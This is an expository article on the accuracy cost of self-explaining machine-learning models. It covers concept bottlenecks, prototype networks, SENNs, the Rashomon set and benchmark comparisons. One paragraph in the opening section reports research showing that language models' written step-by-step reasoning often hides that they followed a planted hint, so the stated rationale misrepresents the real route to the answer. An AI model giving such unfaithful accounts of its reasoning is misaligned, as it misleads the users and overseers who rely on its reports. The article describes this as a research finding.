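# The accuracy cost of stable and faithful explanations in self-explaining models

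## Self-explaining models and the dispute over their accuracy

A machine-learning classifier maps an input, such as a photograph or a defendant's record, to a label. Deep neural networks do this with millions of numerical weights. They are often the most accurate classifiers available, but nobody can tell from the weights why a particular input received its label. Some researchers try to explain the finished network from outside. Others build self-explaining models, in which the explanation is a step in the computation. Researchers have long asked whether building a model this way reduces accuracy, and they still disagree.

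### Explaining a model afterwards, or building the explanation in

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. To find out what drove the scores, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that approximated them. Race carried weight in the linear model, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The linear model is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training for a model that was not designed to explain itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that the linear model may describe a computation COMPAS never performs. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula containing race can mimic one that contains only age and criminal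 history.

For contrast, Rudin offers a model with three rules, which an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. If a 22-year-old with two prior offences asks why the model flagged them, the answer is the rule for 21-to-23-year-olds, which is the rule that produced the prediction. A self-explaining model always computes its prediction from the explanation it displays. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for the idea.

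Rudin also has a more general argument against post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original redundant, since one could simply use the explanation. So any post-hoc explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere, and its reader does not know where. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%. (Even full agreement on the outputs would leave the ProPublica problem, because two formulas can agree on every case in a dataset and use different features.)

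A chatbot's written rationale does not qualify as self-explanation, although it looks like it. When a language model reasons step by step, the steps it writes can influence its answer, but it also receives the original question and can reach the answer by another route. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which experimenters added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. In a larger test with planted hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem, but it also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that may answer "Yes" both when asked whether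 X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

### Three families of self-explaining model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. People can read such a model because each coefficient gives the size and direction of one feature's contribution, and the contributions simply add up. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) keeps the addition and loosens the rest. A neural network computes the coefficients afresh for every input, and concepts can replace the raw features. A concept is an intermediate quantity with a human meaning. The prediction is

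f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in input x, and θᵢ(x), the relevance coefficient, is the weight that concept gets for this input. The explanation is the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). To take invented numbers: if a defendant's prior offences score 0.5 and the coefficient is 2, priors add 1.0 to that defendant's risk score. For another defendant the coefficient might be 1.4.

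The formula alone does not guarantee interpretability, because coefficients that change arbitrarily from one input to the next can determine the entire decision, leaving the model as opaque as any other deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty that pushes the model to behave like a linear one near each input. The network also learns the concepts itself. On image data, it does this by learning to reconstruct each image from them. A person then works out what each concept represents by looking at the training examples that score highest on it. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes like those in 7s.

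Concept bottleneck models take their concepts from people instead. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g maps the input to scores for k named concepts and f maps those scores to the label. For a knee X-ray the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Everything f receives about the X-ray comes through the k scores, hence "bottleneck". Training needs examples that carry both concept annotations and labels. One can train g and f separately, or train them jointly on the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches zero the joint version turns back into an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning, so λ governs how strongly training ties the scores to their names.

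In the third family the explanation is a comparison with stored examples. The prototype network of Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, known as ProtoPNet, learns a set of prototypes p₁, …, pₘ and ties each one to a patch of a training image. It cuts a new image's internal representation into patches z and computes, for each prototype,

sⱼ(x) = max over patches z of log[(‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + ε)],

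where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The score is high when some patch of the new image lies close to the prototype. A weighted sum of the scores then gives the evidence for each class. ProtoPNet needs no labels beyond the class of each training image.

### One photograph, two explanations

Much of the evidence on the last two families comes from one collection of bird photographs, CUB-200-2011. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) describes 11,788 images of 200 species, taken from Flickr. Crowd workers marked the location of 15 body parts and annotated 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a part. The task is hard because some species, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers. Koh and colleagues cut the 312 attributes to 112 and used a majority vote to give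 every bird of a species the same values. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these values match the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Caltech warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, the image collection on which most of the networks in this literature are first trained. Absolute accuracies on CUB may therefore be somewhat inflated for both interpretable and ordinary networks.

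In the concept bottleneck model, g is an image network that turns a photograph of a bird into 112 scores. For a clay-coloured sparrow, the scores for "cone-shaped beak" and "brown wing" might be high and the score for "red wing" low. The label predictor f is a single linear layer. For each of the 200 species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the species with the highest total. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak score is wrong can overwrite it, and f will recompute the species.

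ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. In Chen and colleagues' example, a prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on its best-matching patch, while one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a close lookalike, scores 1.447. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Early in training, the final layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other, so these two scores alone put the clay-coloured sparrow about 3.8 points ahead of the Brewer's sparrow. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the resulting explanation is that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of stored clay-coloured sparrows.

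Both explanations are steps in the model's computation, which no post-hoc method can offer, but they can still be poor explanations. A score named "cone-shaped beak" may respond to something else in the photograph, and two patches with similar representations in the network may not look alike to a person. Researchers therefore look for further properties. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, so a speck of noise on the photograph does not change the reasons given for the same species. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the prediction. Disentanglement means that each concept captures only one factor of variation, so the score for beak shape does not also track wing colour. Training for any of these properties restricts the model further, which may reduce its accuracy.

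### The case for a trade-off and the case against

A simple argument holds that interpretability must reduce accuracy. An interpretability constraint limits the functions that training can choose from, and the best function in the smaller set cannot be more accurate than the best in the full set. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the name "Occam" for this "conflict between simplicity and accuracy". In 2019, Gunning and Aha described a US Defense Department research programme in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and wrote of an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Their graph of this tension ranks deep learning highest for performance and decision trees highest for explainability. The history of concept models fitted this view, since end-to-end neural networks overtook the early versions in accuracy, as Koh and colleagues recount.

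Rudin objects that the graph was not made from data. An earlier version, in the programme's 2016 announcement, had no units on either axis. Rudin also asks whether comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would be a fair test of interpretable models, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. The three-rule model has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations attached, interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because researchers could read the models, they found errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm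 did.

The smaller set can never contain a better best function, but Rudin argues that it may contain one nearly as good. Her argument rests on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy comes within some small margin of the best. Finite, noisy data often leave this set large. A large and varied set probably includes a model that people can read, and if it does, using that model lowers accuracy by at most that margin. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says the argument is strongest where the outcome is partly random given the inputs, as with re-arrest or loan default. In image recognition, where a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, the Rashomon set may be much smaller, and very complex networks dominate.

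The best evidence for Rudin's position comes from tables of criminal records and credit histories, and it does not carry over to CUB. This matters for the models described above because two of the three families became known for their results on images. For vision, Rudin's 2018 case rests on prototype networks, which lose at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on CUB compared with their ordinary counterparts. That result is encouraging, though it still shows some loss.

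Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate on tabular data too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable additive model 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The study describes this gap as a real loss of accuracy, and finds that explanations of the black box recovered most of what the interpretable model would have shown. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that matching a black box with an interpretable model takes a great deal of subject expertise, so the trade-off may instead be between interpretability and specialists' time. Rudin accepts that the effort is considerable but thinks it is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

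Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also dispute the trade-off, but unlike Rudin, who holds that simple models are often enough, they grant that competitive performance often needs a complex model. They try to make the complex model readable one input at a time. A SENN behaves like a linear model around each input and like a deep network overall. They call the conflict between interpretability and performance "apparent" and describe their results as progress towards showing it to be "a false dichotomy". This cautious wording is fair, since their tests ran mostly on small benchmarks. The same paper describes λ, the strength of the stability penalty, as a parameter that trades performance against stability.

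Neither side's general claim settles any particular case. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious, and reports that the dispute continues partly because interpretability has no objective measure, so there is no agreed way to plot the loss of accuracy against it.

### What depends on the answer in medicine and law

Suppose a hospital can choose between a black box and a self-explaining model that misreads two more scans in every hundred. At 10,000 scans a year, that is 200 extra errors, which the hospital must weigh against the errors that the explanations help radiologists catch. If the models are in fact equally accurate, the hospital has little to weigh. The black box's advantage may also be partly illusory. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine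 and nothing about the patient's lungs. Such a shortcut can raise accuracy on test images from the same hospitals but fail when the equipment changes. A self-explaining model that could not use the word would score lower on those test images, and its interpretability would appear to be the reason.

In court, defendants need explanations partly so that they can exercise their right to contest a decision, which might justify a small loss of accuracy. Simple models also have practical benefits. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this; with a three-rule model, they could see it at a glance. Long questionnaires are more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

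Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would give legal consequences to the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model, and a vendor could inflate that gap by putting little effort into the interpretable model.

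## What an accuracy cost is and how to measure it

The accuracy cost of a self-explaining model is the accuracy of a matched baseline minus the model's own accuracy. A matched baseline is an unconstrained model with the same backbone (the network that does most of the processing), training data and tuning effort. If the baseline labels 85% of test cases correctly and the self-explaining model 83%, the accuracy cost is two percentage points. The cost can also be negative, which means the self-explaining model is more accurate. Even with a matched baseline, the cost may be two points on one dataset and zero on another.

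### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

Interpretability has no agreed definition, so *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) studies the effect of requiring it, whatever definition is used. Let H be the set of classifiers that a learning algorithm can choose from, and let H_I be the subset that somebody judges interpretable. If H holds all decision trees, for instance, H_I might hold the trees that fit on a page. The unrestricted learner picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the training data, and the restricted learner does the same within H_I.

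The risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a new case, and R*(H) is the lowest risk of any classifier in H. If the learner picks ĥ, its risk splits into two parts:

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)].

The first part is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the learner sees only a finite sample and may pick a classifier that fits chance patterns in that sample.

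Restricting H to H_I can never lower the approximation error, because the best classifier in H_I also belongs to H, so R*(H_I) ≥ R*(H). The simple argument for a trade-off is based only on this inequality and leaves out the second term.

The estimation error may fall, because a smaller set offers fewer chances for a bad classifier to get a low training error by luck. Call the difference between a classifier's true risk and its training error its gap, and let h* be the best classifier in H. The learner chose ĥ, so its training error is no higher than that of h*. The true risk of ĥ can therefore exceed that of h* by at most the sum of their gaps, which is at most twice the largest gap in H. The largest gap in H_I cannot exceed the largest gap in H. A standard result is that, with high probability, the largest gap in a set is at most about √(d/m), where m is the number of training cases and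 d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. Restriction therefore lowers only the upper bound on the estimation error, and the error itself usually falls too, though this isn't guaranteed.

An invented example shows how the two terms interact:

| Training cases | Set of models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
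|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | free | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 500 | restricted | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 50,000 | free | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 50,000 | restricted | 8% | 0.2% | 8.2% |

With 500 cases, the restricted model is a point more accurate than the unrestricted one, but with 50,000 it is 2.7 points less accurate, even though the models and the task are the same. (If both estimation errors were exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the two models would be equally accurate at about 890 cases.) An accuracy cost therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the model, and finding no cost on a small dataset is little evidence that there will be none on a large one.

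The restricted model did better at 500 cases because it overfitted less, but many ways to reduce overfitting have nothing to do with interpretability, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early. A free model tuned with these might well have beaten 10%.

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when some classifier in the free set is almost perfect, that set's ceiling on estimation error can fall in proportion to d/m, which is much faster than √(d/m). Suppose that d is 400 for the free set and 100 for the restricted one, with 10,000 training cases. Ignoring constants, the free set's ceiling is 400/10,000, or 0.04. If the restricted set contains no near-perfect classifier, it keeps the slower rate, and its ceiling is √(100/10,000), or 0.1. The restricted set is then worse on both terms, the error of its best classifier and the ceiling on its estimation error. This may apply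 to image recognition, where a good network can come close to perfect.

### A good model that nobody can find

A restricted set may contain an excellent classifier that no algorithm can find in reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a type of logical rule called a 3-term DNF formula, which joins three lists of conditions with "or". For example, a lender might approve anyone who is (employed and free of debt) or (a homeowner and insured) or (a student with a guarantor). People can read such a rule easily, but an algorithm that must give its answer in this form cannot learn these rules in time polynomial in the number of features n, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. If they were equal, many problems thought to be hard would be easy.

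The difficulty goes away if the learner can write the rule in a different form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of conditions joined by "and", where each condition takes one item from each of the three original lists and joins them with "or". The lender's rule becomes eight conditions, such as "employed or a homeowner or a student" and "employed or a homeowner or has a guarantor". With n yes-or-no features, each of which may appear plain or negated, there are (2n)³ possible conditions. A learner can start with all of them and quickly remove any that an approved applicant doesn't meet. For 20 features, the starting list has 64,000 conditions, and the remaining list may still be very long.

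The long list can express every rule that the short form can, so requiring the short form does not raise the approximation error in this example. The short form also needs fewer training cases, on the order of n instead of n³. Its only disadvantage is that learning it takes more computation.

Something similar happens with decision trees. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that the B applies to CART, Breiman's own algorithm, which picks splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees that CART misses, often within minutes, though they still need more computing than the simple methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tuned and timed sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, and found that the ones searching explicitly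 for small structures took significantly longer to train. The paper calls this extra training time an "interpretability tax".

An accuracy gap can mean that the set of interpretable models contains no good model, or that training failed to find one. The second is a risk for self-explaining networks because they often have several conflicting loss terms. Longer training and more restarts can help distinguish these cases.

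### Where the restriction model stops fitting

Dziugaite and colleagues classify every classifier as either interpretable or uninterpretable, and the label does not depend on the reader. They label whole classifiers, not single predictions. The stability penalty of a SENN does not fit this scheme well, because explanations become gradually more stable as the penalty weight increases. Each weight can be treated as roughly defining its own restricted set of classifiers, but then the model has one accuracy cost per weight instead of a single cost.

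Their theory also requires that the judgement of which models are interpretable not depend on the training sample. ProtoPNet breaks this condition because it ties its prototypes to patches of training images, so a different sample would permit a different set of models. The comparison of accuracy ceilings then no longer follows, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave sample-dependent sets as an open problem. The split into approximation and estimation error is still a useful way to think about prototype networks, but the theory's guarantees don't apply to them.

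Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, replace the yes-or-no judgement with a number, the depth of the decision tree that it takes to imitate a given classifier. One might expect a gradual exchange, with each extra level of depth buying some accuracy. They prove that, for simple kinds of split, there are only three possibilities. Take a classifier that labels every point inside a sphere as positive:

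- If the splits can test only a point's height, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the classifier, because points inside and outside the sphere can have the same height.
- If the splits can be flat cuts in any direction, trees can come as close as one likes, but no fixed relation between depth and accuracy holds for all data. The more the data crowd towards the sphere's surface, the more cuts it takes.
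- If the data leave an empty margin around the sphere, a polyhedron fits into the margin, and one fixed depth is enough for any data and any accuracy.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore depends on where the data lie as well as on the function it has to approximate. The theorem covers which trees exist, but not how much data or computation it takes to find them.

### Models of nearly equal accuracy

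In the invented example the restriction raised the approximation error by three points. The main reason to hope for a much smaller rise is the Rashomon set, on which Rudin's case rests. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a set of models F, a training loss L̂ and a tolerance θ as

{f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ},

where f̂ is the model with the lowest training loss. If the loss is the error rate, the best model errs on 20% of the training cases and θ is one point, then every model with an error of up to 21% belongs to the set. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states the trade-off in these terms: interpretability has a price in accuracy only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

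A large enough Rashomon set contains a simple model if, as Semenova and colleagues assume, every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, just as a wiggly curve has a smoother curve close to it. If the set holds a ball of radius δ, the simple neighbour of the model at the ball's centre lies inside the ball, and so inside the set. A set that holds ten non-overlapping balls of this size contains at least ten simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example from credit data collected by the scoring company FICO, where a single small decision tree reaches a test accuracy of 72.3%, about the same as the best neural networks and boosted trees.

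Rudin also explains how noise enlarges the set. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, and complex models generalise worse. Analysts respond by moving to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of the models within those kinds perform about equally well.

For small models, the size of the Rashomon set can be measured. Semenova and colleagues estimated the Rashomon ratio, the share of all the models under consideration that fall in the set, for decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. On all 52, allowing more complex models at first lowered the training error while the ratio held steady or grew, but then the error levelled off and the ratio shrank. For larger models, *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends the easier method of running several unrelated algorithms. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic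 regression all score about the same, the set is probably large.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption about simple neighbours. It is plausible for smooth curves over a dozen columns of data, but it is much less obvious that every good bird classifier has a near neighbour that computes the species from 112 named attributes. A large set is also likely to contain some simple model, but that model may not be simple in the way a user wants. And θ limits the loss on training data, so two members of the set can differ in loss by more than θ on new cases.

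### What comparisons on tabular data show

Tabular data is the natural place to test the argument because its columns already have meaning. Most recent comparisons use a generalised additive model (GAM) as the interpretable model. A GAM adds up one curve per feature, such as f₁(age) + f₂(income), and a reader can plot each curve to see how that feature affects the prediction. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees and, by default, also includes terms for some pairs of features.

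Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets, using 68,500 model runs to tune them. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data, which means there could still be an accuracy cost on some of the datasets.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and unusually careful medical comparison. The team trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. Before looking at any results, they set 0.005 AUC as the largest difference they would regard as negligible. The EBM scored 0.843 and the best black box 0.844. Removing two features that mostly reflect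 an existing heart diagnosis, one of them a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05, some fifty times the difference between the EBM and the best black box. The result is solid, but this was an easy test for the EBM because plain logistic regression scored 0.8405, which left more complex models little room to improve. By the rule of thumb above, this task has a large Rashomon set.

The best evidence of a cost comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that was not designed to study interpretability. *TabArena* ran sixteen models on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053, with up to 200 tuning configurations for each model. It ranks the models by Elo, the chess rating, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. With default settings, the EBM rates 1202 and LightGBM, a popular black-box model made of boosted trees, rates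 1206. After tuning, the EBM rates 1236 and LightGBM 1450. When several tuned versions of each model are combined, the EBM rates 1292 and LightGBM 1532, which means LightGBM would be expected to beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

This result conflicts less with Kruschel and colleagues' than it appears to, because Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that loses narrowly nearly every time gets a poor rating. Erickson and colleagues also report that the best method on each dataset has, on average, 14.4% lower error than the tuned and combined EBM and 8.3% lower error than LightGBM. The EBM therefore loses often, but by moderate margins.

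The accuracy cost depends heavily on which interpretable model one picks. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression has an F1 score of 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and an interpretable neural network 0.878, against 0.942 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree model. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.) The cost relative to XGBoost is therefore 47 points for logistic regression but only 6 for the interpretable neural network.

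GAMs are known to lose accuracy where the outcome depends on combinations of many features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also points out. Predicting bicycle rentals is an example, since the effect of the hour presumably depends on whether it is a working day. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports a typical error of 99.8 for an EBM restricted to single features and 49.4 for one that may also use pairs. Koike's own model, a sum of fifteen smooth hills that each cover one or two features, has an error of 66.0. Its hills are easier to read than the EBM's jagged surfaces, but on this dataset the extra readability reduces accuracy compared with the EBM that uses pairs.

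Black boxes are improving too. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares eleven models on 142 datasets, including tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then predict on a new one without further training. These foundation models match or beat the alternatives on most kinds of data with up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks still lead on larger datasets and on data where the test cases come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. The study doesn't measure the accuracy cost of interpretability, because none of the eleven models is a GAM. But its results show that a boosted-tree baseline, the usual choice a few years ago, may now understate that cost on small tables.

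Few of these figures carry over to images. An interpretable model for tabular data receives meaningful features and only has to combine them in a readable way. A self-explaining image model must first produce meaningful features from pixels, which is most of the difficulty. Rudin concedes that the noise argument is also weaker for photographs. The tabular results bear most directly on the final linear layer of a concept bottleneck model. They suggest that this simple layer need not lose much accuracy if the concept scores are accurate and sufficient. They don't measure how much accuracy an image network loses when it is forced to predict through named concepts, and none of these studies trained a model for stable or disentangled explanations.

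### Running a fair comparison

The method of comparison does carry over. It needs a matched baseline, several settings of the interpretability penalty, a measurement of the property the penalty is meant to improve, repeated runs, and results reported as error rates as well as accuracies. Many published comparisons lack at least one of these, and each omission distorts the result differently.

Uneven tuning favours whichever model received more of it. Koike trained BAM ten times on each split of the data, kept the run with the lowest training loss, and left the competing models at fixed settings, mostly their defaults. This favours BAM, so its gap to the EBM on bicycle rentals is probably at least as large as it looks. Billa and colleagues warn that authors who introduce a new model can unintentionally bias a comparison in its favour, and Rudin recalls years of papers whose tiny gains came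 from slightly different preprocessing or from rerunning an experiment until it worked. In interpretability research, such bias usually understates the accuracy cost, because the new model is the interpretable one. Leaving every model at its defaults can also distort a comparison. On TabArena, it would have hidden nearly all of the difference between the EBM and LightGBM.

Even with equal tuning, the measured accuracy cost depends on the baseline. On the *XNNTab* dataset above, the interpretable network scores 0.878, slightly above an ordinary neural network's 0.870 but 6.4 points below XGBoost. The comparison with the ordinary network isolates the effect of interpretability, which is why the definition of accuracy cost uses a matched baseline. Someone deciding which model to deploy also needs the comparison with XGBoost.

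Measuring at a single penalty weight can give almost any drop in accuracy, depending on the weight chosen. The table below shows invented results for a model trained with a stability penalty at several weights λ. The matched baseline is 85.0% accurate. The last column gives the average change in the explanation when the input changes slightly, relative to the model without a penalty.

| λ | Accuracy | Change in explanation |
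|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 81.0% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 70.2% | 0.02 |

Researchers who tested only λ = 0.01 could correctly report that training for stability did not reduce accuracy, but their explanations would be hardly more stable than before. If they tested only λ = 10, they would report a severe loss of accuracy. The row for λ = 0 is also needed to separate the accuracy lost to the architecture (one point) from the accuracy lost to the penalty. Without it, a researcher would attribute both losses to the penalty.

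Researchers should plot the results of the sweep as accuracy against the measured property, not against λ. The scale of λ depends on how each penalty is written, so λ = 1 may constrain one model weakly and another strongly. Two methods are comparable only at equal stability or equal accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran a sweep of this kind for the SENN. Researchers should measure the property on test data, since a network can keep a penalty low on its training data but not on other data. Even a flat curve does not prove that the property has no accuracy cost. In concept models, for instance, some of the accuracy may come from label information hidden in the concept scores.

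Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a difference between models could be due to chance. In the heart-attack study, each model's score had a standard deviation of about 0.002 across seeds, twice the gap between the EBM and the best black box, so a single run could have put either one ahead. Reporting only the best of several runs is worse than reporting a single run because it inflates the score. If accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point across runs, the best of ten will average about 0.8 points above the mean, which is enough to hide a modest accuracy cost. The test set also adds noise, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 80%. Testing both models on the same cases removes part of this noise from the comparison.

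Small experiments also make it easy to mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". With three seeds and a small test set, even a two-point loss in accuracy may not reach significance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues avoided this mistake by calling the EBM non-inferior only where the data ruled out a deficit larger than 0.005, a margin they had fixed in advance.

Finally, equal drops in accuracy can mean very different increases in errors. A one-point drop from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, while a one-point drop from 60% to 59% raises it by 2.5%. On easy benchmarks, such as handwritten digits, nearly every model scores close to 100%, so a small drop in accuracy may be a large relative increase in errors. In the invented example with 50,000 training cases, the restricted model is 2.7 points less accurate than the free one and makes about 50% more mistakes.

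## Faithfulness: when an explanation constrains the prediction

Requiring a faithful explanation can reduce accuracy only if the explanation limits what the model can predict. Some self-explaining designs impose no such limit, so finding no accuracy loss in them doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring faithfulness.

### Faithfulness by construction and by measurement

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classes SENNs and concept bottleneck models as explanations that produce a prediction themselves. The explanation therefore always matches the model's output, which is what people usually mean by "faithful by construction". But this guarantee covers only the last step of the computation, so in a SENN it does not extend to the network that computes the coefficients.

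Faithfulness can also be measured by removing a feature and comparing the change in the prediction with the relevance the explanation gave that feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran this test on SENNs and two post-hoc methods: LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. They correlated the relevance scores with the drops in the predicted class's probability when features were removed.

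Removal is awkward for an ordinary image network because the network needs a full grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to paint over part of the picture in black or an average colour. A sparrow with a black square over its beak is unlike the training images, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. In a SENN, the experimenter can instead set θᵢ to zero, which removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged, without altering the image.

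However, setting a feature's coefficient to zero removes only that feature's own term. The network that computes the coefficients still receives the feature. In the earlier example, prior offences had a coefficient of 2 for one defendant and 1.4 for the other. On tabular data the coefficient network receives every column, so this difference could be due to race, even if race's coefficient is zero for both defendants. The explanation would then give race no relevance. Setting race's coefficient to zero would change nothing, so the test would confirm an explanation that omits the effect of race.

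### Any network can be written as a SENN

Take any black box f and any set of concepts. Wherever h₁(x) is not zero, let

θ₁(x) = f(x) / h₁(x), and θ₂(x) = … = θₖ(x) = 0.

The SENN formula then gives θ₁(x)h₁(x) = f(x), the black box's output. (Where h₁(x) is zero, the constant term θ₀ can supply the output if it is also allowed to vary with the input.) With several classes, the same construction works for each class's score. The new model has the form of a SENN and makes exactly the same predictions as the black box, so it loses no accuracy. The contributions in its explanation sum exactly to the output, but the explanation is worthless because it credits concept 1 with every prediction, regardless of what concept 1 is.

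Suppose a black box gives a defendant a risk score of 1.0, and the defendant's feature values are 0.5 for prior offences and 0.8 for age. A linear explanation can reproduce the score with a coefficient of 2 on prior offences and zero on age, or with zero on prior offences and 1.25 on age. Infinitely many combinations in between also work, because the prediction determines only the sum of the two features' contributions.

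The removal test also fails to detect this trick. Setting θ₁ to zero reduces the score to zero, and setting any other coefficient to zero changes nothing. If f(x) and h₁(x) are positive, the relevance scores and the drops in score have a correlation of exactly 1. A test that altered the input would do better, because changing the defendant's age may change the score even though the explanation gave age no relevance.

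Under the restriction model, the SENN form leaves the set of available classifiers as large as before, so it cannot raise the approximation error. This fits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's results. Without the stability penalty, their SENN reached 99.11% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits, slightly above typical results for LeNet, the standard network it was adapted from. That is a fair result for an unconstrained network, but it isn't evidence that explanations can be made faithful without reducing accuracy.

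In their COMPAS experiment, the SENN scored 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%. The concepts were the raw columns, so a SENN with fixed coefficients would have been a linear model much like logistic regression. The gain of 3.5 points therefore comes mostly from letting the coefficients vary between defendants, and the explanation does not show why they vary. Only the stability penalty limits that variation, so it is worth measuring how much the penalty reduces accuracy, rather than how much the formula does.

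### What a concept bottleneck rules out

A concept bottleneck model predicts from its concept scores alone, so two photographs with identical scores get the same label, even if they look different. Suppose 100 photographs have identical scores, and 70 show clay-coloured sparrows and 30 show Brewer's sparrows. Any label predictor can get at most 70 of them right. A black box could use the pixels to separate the two species, and so could a SENN with the same concepts, because its coefficients depend on the whole image.

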